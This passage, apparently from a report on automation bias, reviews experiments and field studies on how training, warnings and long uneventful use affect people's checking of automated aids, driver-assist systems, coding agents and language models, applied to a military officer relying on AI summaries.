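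Practising with a reliable machine may even be counterproductive, because the longer people see it produce correct results, the less they check them.

Lack of skill usually isn't the problem either. Many of the students in Manzey and colleagues' study accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis even though they had passed a test on diagnosing faults by hand. They needed that practice to be able to check the aid, but it didn't ensure that they would.

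Training can also target attention. In variable-priority training, people practise several tasks at once, shifting their focus from one to another, to get better at dividing their attention. Ulla Metzger and colleagues applied this method to complacency in 2000. It is a sensible response to the 1993 experiment, where people neglected the gauges while busy with the joystick and the fuel. It is less useful to someone who opens the right source but doesn't take in the contents.

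### Warnings, orders and explanations

In an experiment with 144 students, which the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues published in 2000, telling people to check worked less well than explaining why people fail to check. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail.

The students tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. A computer aid announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters said that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges and the map were always right. They then gave three versions of the training. They told one group that it could verify the aid's instructions and a second group that it had to. The third group also had to verify, but the experimenters explained to it that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described omission and commission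 errors, and said how to avoid them.

After five minutes of practice, the students went straight on to four simulated flights. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Students could verify | 3.84 |
| Students must verify | 3.31 |
| Students must verify, and learned about the errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a reliable difference. The order to verify had no detectable effect on its own, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's messages. No version of the training reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six.

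The best-taught students followed about a third fewer of the wrong instructions than students with the ordinary training, which is a good result for a few minutes of explanation. But they still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, so Parasuraman and Manzey's review was right to conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, if preventing it means eliminating it.

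But the test began minutes after the lesson, and 12 errors in four short flights prevented a long run of correct output. The experiment therefore shows what an explanation achieves when it is fresh and the machine's frequent errors keep confirming it. In week eleven, the officer has neither a fresh explanation nor frequent errors to confirm it.

Another of Skitka's experiments gives a reason to doubt that teaching people the correct error rate is enough for calibrated reliance, because the participants largely did not act on what they believed about the machine. Forty students used an aid that announced 94 percent of events, and afterward they estimated the figure at about 81 percent. They also knew that their gauges were always accurate, yet they followed an average of 3.9 of the aid's six wrong instructions. However, they gave their estimates after meeting the errors and may have thought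 better of the aid earlier.

### A second person

Skitka's experiment also tested whether two people do better than one. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone.

The co-pilots' lapses are understandable because the experimenters gave each of them 75 multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties, and they were often looking at those instead of monitoring. The result suggests that a busy colleague who shares responsibility for a summary may not be a reliable check, but it is weaker evidence about a second officer whose only job is to compare the summary with its sources.

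Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in 2001 on 48 airline pilots and again found that a second crew member did not solve the problem. According to Skitka's report, the companion experiment with pilots used only two-person crews. It therefore shows that professional crews make these errors, but the direct comparison between one person and two comes from the experiment with students.

### Meeting failures in training

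The most promising kind of training lets people experience the machine's failures. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people using the simulated life-support system. Half saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the other half were only told that it could fail.

Participants who had encountered wrong diagnoses opened more of the readings needed to verify later diagnoses, but still not all of them. During the test, 21 percent of all participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and these participants had tended to check less.

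Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then studied the aid's other kind of failure, giving no alarm when something broke. After a day learning to work by hand, 23 engineering students returned for a second session and trained with the aid on ten faults. The aid missed two of the faults for about half of the students and caught all ten for the rest, who were only warned that it might fail and told to cross-check.

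The test followed in the same session and lasted 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Eighty percent of the students who had only been warned failed to notice the miss in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms in training.

Before that failure, the students who had experienced missed alarms also checked the system more when no alarm was on, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14. The difference did not shrink over the nine correct results.

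The group that had met missed alarms had only 11 students, so 18 percent is two people, and the true effect could be much smaller. These students also had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how well they had done after each 20-minute unit. Some of the benefit may have come from practising a routine with feedback rather than from the failures. Still, the difference between the two groups was large, and both had heard the same warning.

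The students without this training caught up quickly. When the aid missed another fault, only two correct results later, 22 percent of them overlooked it, about the same as the 18 percent of trained students who did. One miss by the aid during the test had roughly the same effect as two during training. This is some of the clearest evidence for a first-failure effect, and it suggests that the purpose of failure training is to let people experience their first failure where it does no damage.

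### The lesson stays where people learned it

Experiencing missed alarms did not improve how students checked diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60 percent of the necessary readings. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 percent of the students accepted it, split almost evenly between the two groups. In the earlier experiment, Bahner and colleagues found that people who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more carefully but did not look at the system any more often when no alarm was on.

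Bahner and colleagues saw a benefit in this, since people who distrust only the part of a machine that fails are closer to calibrated reliance. Foroughi and colleagues found that people spread their attention evenly over three displays of different reliability, which seems to conflict with this result, but those displays all did the same job. Watching for a fault that triggers no alarm is a different activity from verifying a diagnosis on the screen, and people can easily learn one without the other.

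This narrowness is a serious drawback for training. If an instructor shows the officer a summary with an invented figure, she may become careful about figures but still never search a report for a paragraph that the summary left out. The instructor could add examples of a dropped paragraph and a quotation attributed to the wrong unit, but a language model can go wrong in more ways than a life-support simulator with nine faults.

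In an experiment published in 2016, Jürgen Sauer, Alain Chavaillaz and David Wastell trained 45 people for three and a half hours with automation that either was fully reliable, sometimes misdiagnosed faults, or sometimes missed them. A week later, the participants worked with the automation for three hours and encountered both kinds of failure. Those who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis, possibly because every diagnosis the automation gave them in training had been right.

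The training had also left the groups with different levels of trust, and these differences disappeared during the three-hour test. Experience seems to have overridden this effect of the training, but everyone encountered failures in the test, so good results alone did not even out their trust. Trust may also be the wrong thing to measure, since students in Reichenbach and colleagues' study kept checking more thoroughly after an early failure even once their trust had recovered.

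### How many failures to show

The officer's model makes only about one error in eleven weeks, so a realistic course would show almost no failures. Trainers have to make failures more frequent, as Bahner and colleagues did with two in ten, and trainees therefore see failures far more often in the course than they will in their daily work with the real machine.

The cost model for the officer's colleague gives a rough idea of what happens next. In the original example, he relied on his instructor's warning and stopped checking after 29 clean summaries. Suppose his training instead includes ten summaries, two of them wrong, and he counts these ten like any others. His estimate of the error rate starts at 2/10 and falls to 2/(10 + *n*) after *n* clean summaries. It reaches the break-even point of 1/48 after 86, so he stops after 87. He checks three times as many summaries as before, but still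 stops after about 14 and a half hours of checking.

Real people could give training failures more or less weight than a tally would. A failure that embarrassed a trainee in front of the class might count for more than two cases in a tally. But he also knows that the instructor planted the errors, so he may dismiss them as evidence of how often the model fails at work. The experiments so far do not settle this, because their participants trained and worked in the same laboratory with the same experimenters.

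### Courses for users of language models

The few experiments on language models fit the older research. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o. Some got error-free advice, and others got advice into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of the physicians consulted the model and that those given the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

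Twenty hours of training did not make the physicians immune to bad advice. But all of them had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The comparison also overstates the harm of bad advice, because the other group received correct advice. Even a physician who ignored every flawed suggestion would have lacked that help. With only six cases, the physicians had no time to grow used to a reliable model.

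A warning can also change people's general attitude to AI without changing how they respond to a particular false statement. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study that tried to "inoculate" people by warning them about AI as a source of information. Their general trust in AI fell, but misinformation from the AI influenced their reasoning just as much. Skitka's students likewise underrated their aid but still followed it.

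The same paper describes a study of habits that a course might address more directly. Seventy-seven people solved a quiz, summarized an article and planned a trip using a language model into which researchers had planted plausible misinformation. People who relied on it too much tended not to read the task properly and to copy whole paragraphs, and some hesitated over false information but accepted it. Those who relied on it less read the task carefully first. An instructor could have trainees read the engineers' report before they see the summary, although the study only observed habits and did not test whether teaching the better ones helps.

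Some medical educators now combine lectures with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year students heard about the capabilities and limits of AI and then worked with a chatbot built for the exercise. The educators noted that research on automation bias at this stage of medical training is still limited.

### Does experience overwrite the lesson?

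None of the training experiments gave participants nearly as much experience as the officer, who had seen 2,000 correct items in ten weeks. Skitka tested students within the hour, Bahner tested participants after nine correct results, and Reichenbach did so after at most 20. Sauer and colleagues waited a week, but their participants could not use the automation in the meantime.

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and a set distance from the car ahead, but its sensors cannot handle every situation, so drivers have to know when to take over. Matthias Beggiato's doctoral dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*, includes a simulator experiment in which 51 people drove the same 56 kilometres of highway three times within six weeks. One group read a correct description of the system, another read one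 that left out its problems, and a third read one that included problems which never occurred.

The drivers also had a visual side task, which Beggiato used to measure their awareness of trouble, since a driver who expects a problem should stop doing it. Correctly informed drivers stopped when a situation exceeded the system's limits. Drivers who had read the flattering description began to do so only after a limit had surprised them once. Drivers given the exaggerated warnings tended to drop the problems that never occurred from their understanding of the system, and their awareness had fallen by the second drive.

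This is the most direct demonstration that uneventful use can undo a warning, although the warning in this case was false. The drivers had heard about problems that the system didn't have, so they understood it better once they forgot those problems. But a driver on her second uneventful trip can't tell a false warning from a true one about a rare problem.

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, studied fifteen drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control. The drivers read the owner's manual, which warned accurately of the system's limits, and then drove the same route on real roads ten times over two months. Their trust rose and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. They tended to forget the limits they had read about but never encountered.

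This study comes closer than any other here to showing that experience overwrites what people learn in a classroom, but it still falls short. Its fifteen participants only read a manual, which is minimal training. The researchers measured what the drivers understood, not whether they would have reacted when a limit of the system mattered. They also had no group that read the manual and then drove for two months without the system, so ordinary forgetting could explain the result as well as uneventful driving does.

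Beggiato and colleagues recommended periodically reminding drivers of the system's limits. Whether that would be enough depends on why drivers stopped taking the limits into account. A reminder is enough for a driver who has stopped thinking about them. But a driver who has concluded from two months of smooth driving that the limits don't matter will weigh the reminder against that experience, and in Barron and colleagues' gambles, a warning had less effect when it came after safe experience.

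Experience can also improve people's understanding of a system. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (2022) followed 39 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Over six months, their understanding of the system improved on average, mostly because they learned more about its limits.

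This is more consistent with Beggiato's results than it seems. People learn about the failures they encounter, and owners who drive wherever they like will run into some limits that drivers who repeat one route keep missing. The owners had also answered the same kind of questions about the system six times, which may have worked as a reminder.

Despite the more encouraging average, owners who knew little at the start did not improve, and some knew less at the end. Some of them were also very confident. As a group, the owners ended up knowing more than people who had received only nominal training in an earlier study, but less than people who had received thorough training, so six months of use did not replace a good course. Because the owners had not taken such a course, the study cannot show how six months of use would have changed its effects.

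There is direct evidence that people who have only heard a warning handle a machine's first failure worse than people who have met such a failure, and that limits users never meet can fade from their understanding within weeks. It is an inference that this fading makes trained people check less after months of use, and a further inference that good results, and not just the passing of time, cause the decline. Both are plausible because people respond differently to odds they are told and odds they experience. But no published study seems to have followed trained users of a language model for months while recording how they checked its output.

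Such a study would need four groups. Some people would take the course and some would not, and half of each group would then use the model for three months while the other half did similar work without it. The researchers would plant the same errors at the start and end of that period. If experience with the model undoes the training, the trained users should end up checking about as little as the untrained users, while trained people who had not used the model should still check more. If checking declined equally in both trained groups, the officer's ten weeks of correct summaries would not explain the decline, and her commander would do better to repeat the course than to worry about the model's good record.

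## What happens over weeks and months of real use

Most field evidence on how people supervise a reliable machine over several weeks comes from cars. A partially automated car steers and holds its speed well on a highway, but the driver is supposed to supervise it the whole time, and a camera can record whether she does.

### Four weeks in a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lend Volvo S90 sedans to commuters around Boston for four weeks each. The cars had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a system that also keeps the car in the middle of its lane. After about 90 minutes of individual training, people drove the car as they would their own. Analysts used video from the cars to note when drivers handled a phone or the car's controls and when they took both hands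 off the wheel.

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, reported that the first ten drivers were more likely to disengage from driving the longer they used Pilot Assist. With cruise control alone, they were no more disengaged than when they drove manually.

After a month with Pilot Assist, ten Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel, according to corrected figures from IIHS. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) originally covered 20 drivers, ten of them with Pilot Assist, and reported that disengagement with Pilot Assist more than doubled. IIHS then discovered coding errors in the Volvo data. Analysts recoded all the Volvo footage, and the researchers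 dropped the ten people who had driven a different car.

The figure of 17 may come from confusing two comparisons. In a later analysis of the same ten drivers, their odds of having both hands off the wheel while using Pilot Assist in the last two weeks were 17 times their odds when driving manually, but about ten times their odds when using Pilot Assist in the first two weeks.

That analysis also covered two more groups of drivers. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) split the drivers into groups because Volvo updated the cars' software twice during the project. Group A drove before the updates, group B between them and group C after both. The figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Rinse and repeat* (2024). Drivers counted as distracted if their hands were busy with something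 such as a phone, food or a hairbrush.

| Group | Footage with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Time distracted with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 | Time distracted when driving manually, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6 and 1.0 hours | 5.7 and 18.8 percent | 12.1 and 16.8 percent |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4 and 0.6 hours | 7.4 and 24.7 percent | 12.8 and 9.6 percent |
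| C (9 drivers) | 18.0 and 7.9 hours | 31.8 and 33.7 percent | 15.2 and 18.7 percent |

Groups A and B behaved as a theory of learned neglect predicts. At first they were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, as if they were monitoring it, but they ended up more distracted. Group C was distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, and this hardly changed.

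The disagreement has several possible causes. The training for groups A and B emphasised the system's limits, while the training for group C emphasised its benefits. The updated software kept steering in places where the old version had stopped. Group C's drivers also used Pilot Assist far more, averaging two hours each in the first two weeks of footage, compared with 10 to 15 minutes in the other groups. If people stop watching after half an hour of smooth highway driving, group C would have reached that point within days, and a two-week average would hide the change. Reagan and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

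The trials recorded little driving with Pilot Assist, especially in groups A and B. In group A, drivers had both hands off the wheel for 6.2 percent of the later Pilot Assist footage, which is less than four minutes in total for ten people. Distraction increased overall in both groups, but the increase was statistically significant only in group B. That increase came from eating, grooming and similar tasks, and a few long meals could account for much of it. Group B's use of phones and car controls fell.

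Groups A and C also became more distracted when driving manually, perhaps because they were getting used to the car and the cameras. This familiarity cannot explain all of the increase in distraction with Pilot Assist in group A, or any of the increase in group B, which became less distracted when driving manually.

Not every field study finds that drivers make less mental effort over time. Reagan and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which McDonnell and colleagues retested drivers after six weeks with a partly automated car. The drivers' mental workload was higher with the automation than without it, and it had fallen since their first drive only on a simple stretch of interstate.

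The Volvo trials also measured what drivers did with their hands, not whether they missed a failure. For evidence on missed failures, Reagan and colleagues cite another experiment from 2023. Drivers using partial automation in that experiment took up other tasks and then failed to recover when the automation went wrong, even though the experimenters had told them to watch for a failure.

The Volvo results suggest measuring an officer's experience with a language model in hours of use instead of weeks. An officer who reads 40 summaries a day may get through the cautious stage within her first week, so a researcher who first looked at her checking after a month would miss the decline.

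### Developers who stop approving each step

Software developers have left a much larger record. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. When Anthropic collected the data described here, users had to approve each action by default, but they could turn approvals off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers use from late 2025 to early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. At around 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent, and it had risen gradually in between. Interruptions became more common too. People with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 percent. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from the user's instruction until it stops.)

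Anthropic concluded that experienced users still supervise the agent, but differently. New users approve each step in advance and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

This may be true, but the interruptions are weak evidence for it. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one. Once she turns approvals off, she has to interrupt it, so her interruptions could rise even if she stopped the agent no more often. About 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, but people also interrupt for reasons unrelated to errors. Another 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

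Neither figure measures checking directly. A developer can approve every command without reading it, or skip the approvals and test the finished program thoroughly. Testing at the end makes sense in software, where running a program often shows whether it works. Anthropic expects the move away from step-by-step approval to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where verifying the output takes as much expertise as producing it. Much staff work is like that. If a summary gives the wrong load limit for a bridge, for example, opening the document doesn't reveal the error.

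### One dangerous command

A later test by Anthropic did measure whether people catch errors. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to use the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

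Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. People refused about 17 percent of the time early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had an interest in a low score, because it published the results in an announcement that Claude Code would stop asking most subscribers for these approvals and use an automated check instead. This is no reason to think anyone miscounted, but the announcement omits margins of error and the number of testers at each stage. If only 40 people saw the dangerous command after 50 requests, a rate of 5 percent would be two people.

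The timing of the dangerous command also matters, and Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose it. If the command always appeared an hour into the session, the testers who had already answered 50 requests would be the fastest, and they may have been reading least carefully from the beginning. The refusal rate would then be lower after 50 requests even if nobody's attention had declined.

Randomly choosing when the dangerous command appears would not completely solve this problem, because a tester who finishes after 30 requests cannot receive it as her 60th. A fair comparison would include only testers whose sessions ran past 50 requests, some of whom got the command early and some late. Even then, the drop could come from tiredness as well as from a run of harmless requests, so some testers would need a long break before the dangerous command.

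The early figure may matter more than the decline. If 83 percent of people approved a dangerous command early in the session, most of the failures did not depend on seeing 50 harmless requests first. The testers may have brought the habit from earlier work, or they may not have recognised the command as dangerous. A control group that saw the same commands one at a time, with no other task, would have shown how often people could recognise the dangerous ones. The testers also had little to lose, because the code belonged to somebody else and the environment existed only for the study.

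Ordinary users refuse about 3 percent of permission requests. Most commands are safe, so that rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. But testers who saw the dangerous command late in a session refused it only about 5 percent of the time. The two groups were different people doing different work, but the comparison suggests that late in a session, the content of a request had little effect on whether testers approved it.

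Claude Code users do push back when the agent presents a plan for approval, rejecting it 39 percent of the time. Some of these rejections reflect taste rather than an error, since a user can dislike a workable plan. But the rate also suggests that people haven't stopped reading what the agent writes. They answer a few requests about what to do more carefully than dozens of requests about how to do it. Staff officers asked to tick a box for each of 200 figures a week might give the same reflexive approval.

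### Reliance that starts high

The testers' high approval rate early in their sessions and the distraction of group C's drivers are both evidence that people don't always stop checking because a machine has earned their trust. If they did, their reliance would start low and grow. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this pattern more directly in four experiments with language models.

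Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the last conversation, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant changed it.

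In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. In the second, 128 students got no such feedback. In the third, 420 students were randomly assigned to get feedback or not, and the last conversation was harder for the adviser, which had to argue against the correct answer the student felt surest of. Some of these students saw only a one-line hint from the AI instead of having a conversation. The fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisers, and everyone got feedback.

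| Experiment and condition | Persuaded after helpful record | Persuaded after mixed record | Persuaded after unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with feedback | 95 percent | 80 percent | 61 percent |
| 2, no feedback | 90 percent | 88 percent | 89 percent |
| 3, conversation with feedback | 67 percent | not tested | 21 percent |
| 3, conversation without feedback | 38 percent | not tested | 48 percent |
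| 4, language model with feedback | 90 percent | 55 percent | not tested |
| 4, human adviser with feedback | 51 percent | 45 percent | not tested |

Students who received feedback relied less on an adviser that had been wrong. When students received no feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four was as persuasive as one that had always been right (the 10-point gap in the third experiment could easily be chance). We would expect this with censored feedback, because the students could not count errors they never learned about.

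Participants also relied heavily on the language model before it had any record. In the fourth experiment, they sided with the model in 83 percent of the first conversations in which it disagreed with them, and with human advisers in 50 percent. After four helpful conversations, the model's rate was 90 percent, not a statistically significant increase. Jones and colleagues concluded that people start out trusting a language model and lose that trust when they find errors.

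But the planned comparison was poorly suited to detecting a rise, because a true answer is easier to defend and the model argued for the truth in about 80 percent of the first conversations but only about half of the last ones. When Jones and colleagues compared conversations in which the truth was equally common, a helpful record raised the model's success from 74 to 90 percent. This analysis was exploratory, and a different correction for the same problem gave a weaker result. In the first experiment, the helpful adviser's success also rose, from 80 percent in the first conversation to 95 percent in the fourth. So a good record probably does increase reliance, but reliance has little room to grow when it starts at 80 percent.

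Being persuaded also differs from neglecting to check. Participants had no source to open and had got only about half the questions right on their own, so deferring to a well-informed adviser was often sensible. The model's arguments also accounted for much of the persuasion. In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42 percent of students, while hints alone persuaded 17 percent. Apparent trust in the first conversation may therefore be partly the effect of a good argument.

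These experiments therefore do not show that trained checking stays constant. An officer who opened every source for ten weeks did not start with full reliance. But many of her colleagues, with less training or diligence, may rely fully on the AI from the start, as Jones's participants did, and their checking would show no decline because they hardly checked to begin with.

People can also gain confidence in a language model without any evidence that it was right. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a staff retreat or a camping trip. In one study, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive a plan from GPT-4 or not. Receiving the plan raised people's confidence in the AI and in themselves, although nobody told them whether the plan was any good. The researchers had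 removed a key step from every plan, and people who relied on the advice tended to leave that step out of their own plans.

This seems to conflict with the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which reliance did not grow without feedback. But that experiment measured changed answers, whereas this study measured confidence, and in several of the studies described earlier, people's opinion of a machine did not match their behaviour. Reading four fluent plans may improve people's opinion of a model without affecting how they use it.

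### Recruiters with a better machine

People might also put in little effort from the start because they have heard the machine is good. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, a researcher at Harvard Business School, built a mathematical model of this. In his model, the better the AI, the less a person gains by working hard, so a very good AI can lead to a worse combined result than a mediocre one.

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each. He randomly assigned them AI of different quality, and those with lower-quality AI were less likely to select its recommended candidate automatically, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Big Think reports that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, made worse decisions and did not improve as they went along, while those with the weaker AI became better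 at working with it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), in its review of earlier research, adds that experienced recruiters benefited from the weaker AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had the better AI.

The experiment is good evidence that an AI's quality affects how hard professionals work, because it assigned the AIs at random. It does not show what happens over months, since 44 résumés is a few days' work at most. The task was also somewhat artificial. Collins (2024) notes in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, and that the data came from an international test of adult skills.

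Dell'Acqua's explanation also differs from learned carelessness. A sensible person who expects good advice will put less effort into second-guessing it from the first résumé, so his recruiters didn't need a long run of good results to ease off. Giving recruiters more to gain from a good decision might help, but fewer correct results would not.

### Following the same people

A few recent studies have followed users of language models for weeks or months, but they mainly recorded what people thought or said about their use.

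For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52 to 96 percent. People stayed confident that the AI's solutions to difficult problems were correct, but became less confident that they could prove it. This is worrying because confidence in an answer should depend partly on being able to check it.

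The samples are too small to rely on, though. Between 21 and 36 people answered each survey, and they were not all the same people. In the last survey, each person accounted for more than four percentage points. Hümmer and colleagues call the work a pilot and ran no statistical tests. They also asked whether people felt able to verify an answer, which does not show whether they tried.

In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of repeated sessions with a chatbot, people rated it as more competent and more useful over time. Ratings rose in every version of the experiment, so the increase did not depend on personalisation, the feature being tested. Users may have been learning how to get better answers, in which case the higher ratings were accurate. The study provides some evidence that trust grows with use, but no evidence that people check less.

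*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) comes closer to describing a change in behaviour. People used a fact-checking chatbot over four weeks and described in their own words how they judged news stories. The researchers classified 14 of them (21 percent) as having moved from active judgement to passive acceptance. One of the 14 wrote at first that the chatbot had given her useful ideas and that she thought she was improving. Four weeks later she described herself as "fairly passive", because the chatbot was checking the stories for her.

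She still knew and could say that a careful reader consults several sources, but she had handed that job over. Nearly four in five participants did not follow this pattern, and the classification is based on what people wrote, not on a record of what they opened. Some passivity is also to be expected, because anyone who uses a chatbot to check facts has asked it to do part of the checking.

People may also reserve their checking for what matters. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 192 German-speaking users described how they handle a model's false statements. Most used the model for ideas, structure or wording. They often verified output that was important to their work or private lives, and usually accepted answers to minor questions without checking. A fall in the overall rate of checking could therefore be harmless if people still check the important items.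 But these are users' own accounts, and they may overstate how often people check because careful moments are easier to remember.

The longest account, in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), describes one doctoral student who used ChatGPT to write code for statistical analysis. For a long time she asked it for whatever she needed, and she forgot how to write the code herself. After it failed twice in a row, she went back to reading documentation and original sources first, and used ChatGPT only as a last resort or for tasks that did not have to be completely accurate.

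Her two years contain both of Parasuraman and Manzey's loops. Her checking declined over a long period, then recovered suddenly after failures she could not miss. By the time those failures gave her a reason to check, she had lost some of the skill she needed to do it, an effect that laboratory sessions are too short to reveal. Her laboratory later banned language models for some kinds of work, so her new caution was no longer entirely her own choice. One student's recollections cannot show how common this is.

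### What else could produce these trends

The share of Claude Code sessions without approvals rose from 20 to over 40 percent. A similar rise could occur without any user changing her behaviour, so the increase may not reflect growing trust, even though it seems to.

Suppose 1,000 people start using the agent, and 200 of them turn approvals off on the first day. These 200 enjoy the speed, and 160 of them are still using the agent months later. The other 800 get tired of answering requests, and only 240 of them stay. Of the 400 remaining users, 160 work without approvals, so the share has doubled from 20 to 40 percent through dropout alone.

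Dropout could also have shaped Anthropic's curve. The curve includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026. To reach 750 sessions in those five months, a person had to average about five a day. Such people are unlikely to resemble the average newcomer. Anthropic could test for dropout by checking how the users who reached 750 sessions behaved in their first 50.

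A milder form of dropout may have affected the Volvo trials. Nobody left, but drivers could choose when to use Pilot Assist, and they used automation somewhat less in the second half. Reagan and colleagues suggested that some drivers had tried the system cautiously and then decided not to use it. If the most careful drivers turned it off, careless drivers would make up more of the later footage.

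A less worrying explanation is that the models improved. A user's 750th session usually takes place months after her first, often with a newer model. If that model makes half as many mistakes, less supervision may be calibrated reliance rather than neglect. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes.

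Anthropic has some evidence that better models are only part of the explanation. The agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, and they grew smoothly instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. But this evidence is about the length of the longest turns, not approvals, and users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do. If thousands of people made that discovery at different times, the growth would look smooth even if better models caused it.

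People also changed what they used the agent for. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while the combined share for writing and data analysis grew from about 10 to 20 percent. Anthropic estimated that the average session's value rose by 27 percent, based on a comparison with freelance job ads.

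Supervision varies with the task. In other software built on Anthropic's models, 87 percent of an agent's actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex ones. One reason is that approving 300 steps one by one is impractical. A user who moves from small repairs to large projects may therefore turn off approvals without trusting the agent any more than before. The same move could explain the growing number of interruptions, because harder projects need more guidance.

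Settings can also have a large effect. Anthropic turned approvals on by default for new Claude Code users, so some of the later change may just be people finding the setting that turns them off. By June 2026, 62 percent of users had at some point either turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system. That takes one decision, after which the requests stop. Someone who still sees every request may instead read each one a little less carefully, which is a very different change, although both would show up as less checking.

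From August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans no longer prompted users for approval by default. A plot of manual approvals over that year would therefore show a sharp drop in mid-August, but almost all of it would reflect the new default rather than a change in users' trust.

Learned neglect could still contribute alongside all of these. To isolate it, researchers could plant errors at the start and end of several months of use, as in the study outlined for trained users, but they would also have to keep the tasks, model and settings the same. The Volvo trials come closest because they compared the same drivers in the same cars, mostly with the same software, and used their manual driving as a baseline. But they included no planted errors and only about 31 hours of driving with Pilot Assist, most of it by group C. Anthropic's usage records cover far more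 people and hours, but the users' tasks, models and settings were all changing at once.

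## What this means for a military staff using a language model for months

The officer with the bridge summary is invented, but her way of working is now common in the American military. In December 2025, the Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a website where service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial language models, starting with Google's Gemini. The department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three may handle sensitive information if it is unclassified.

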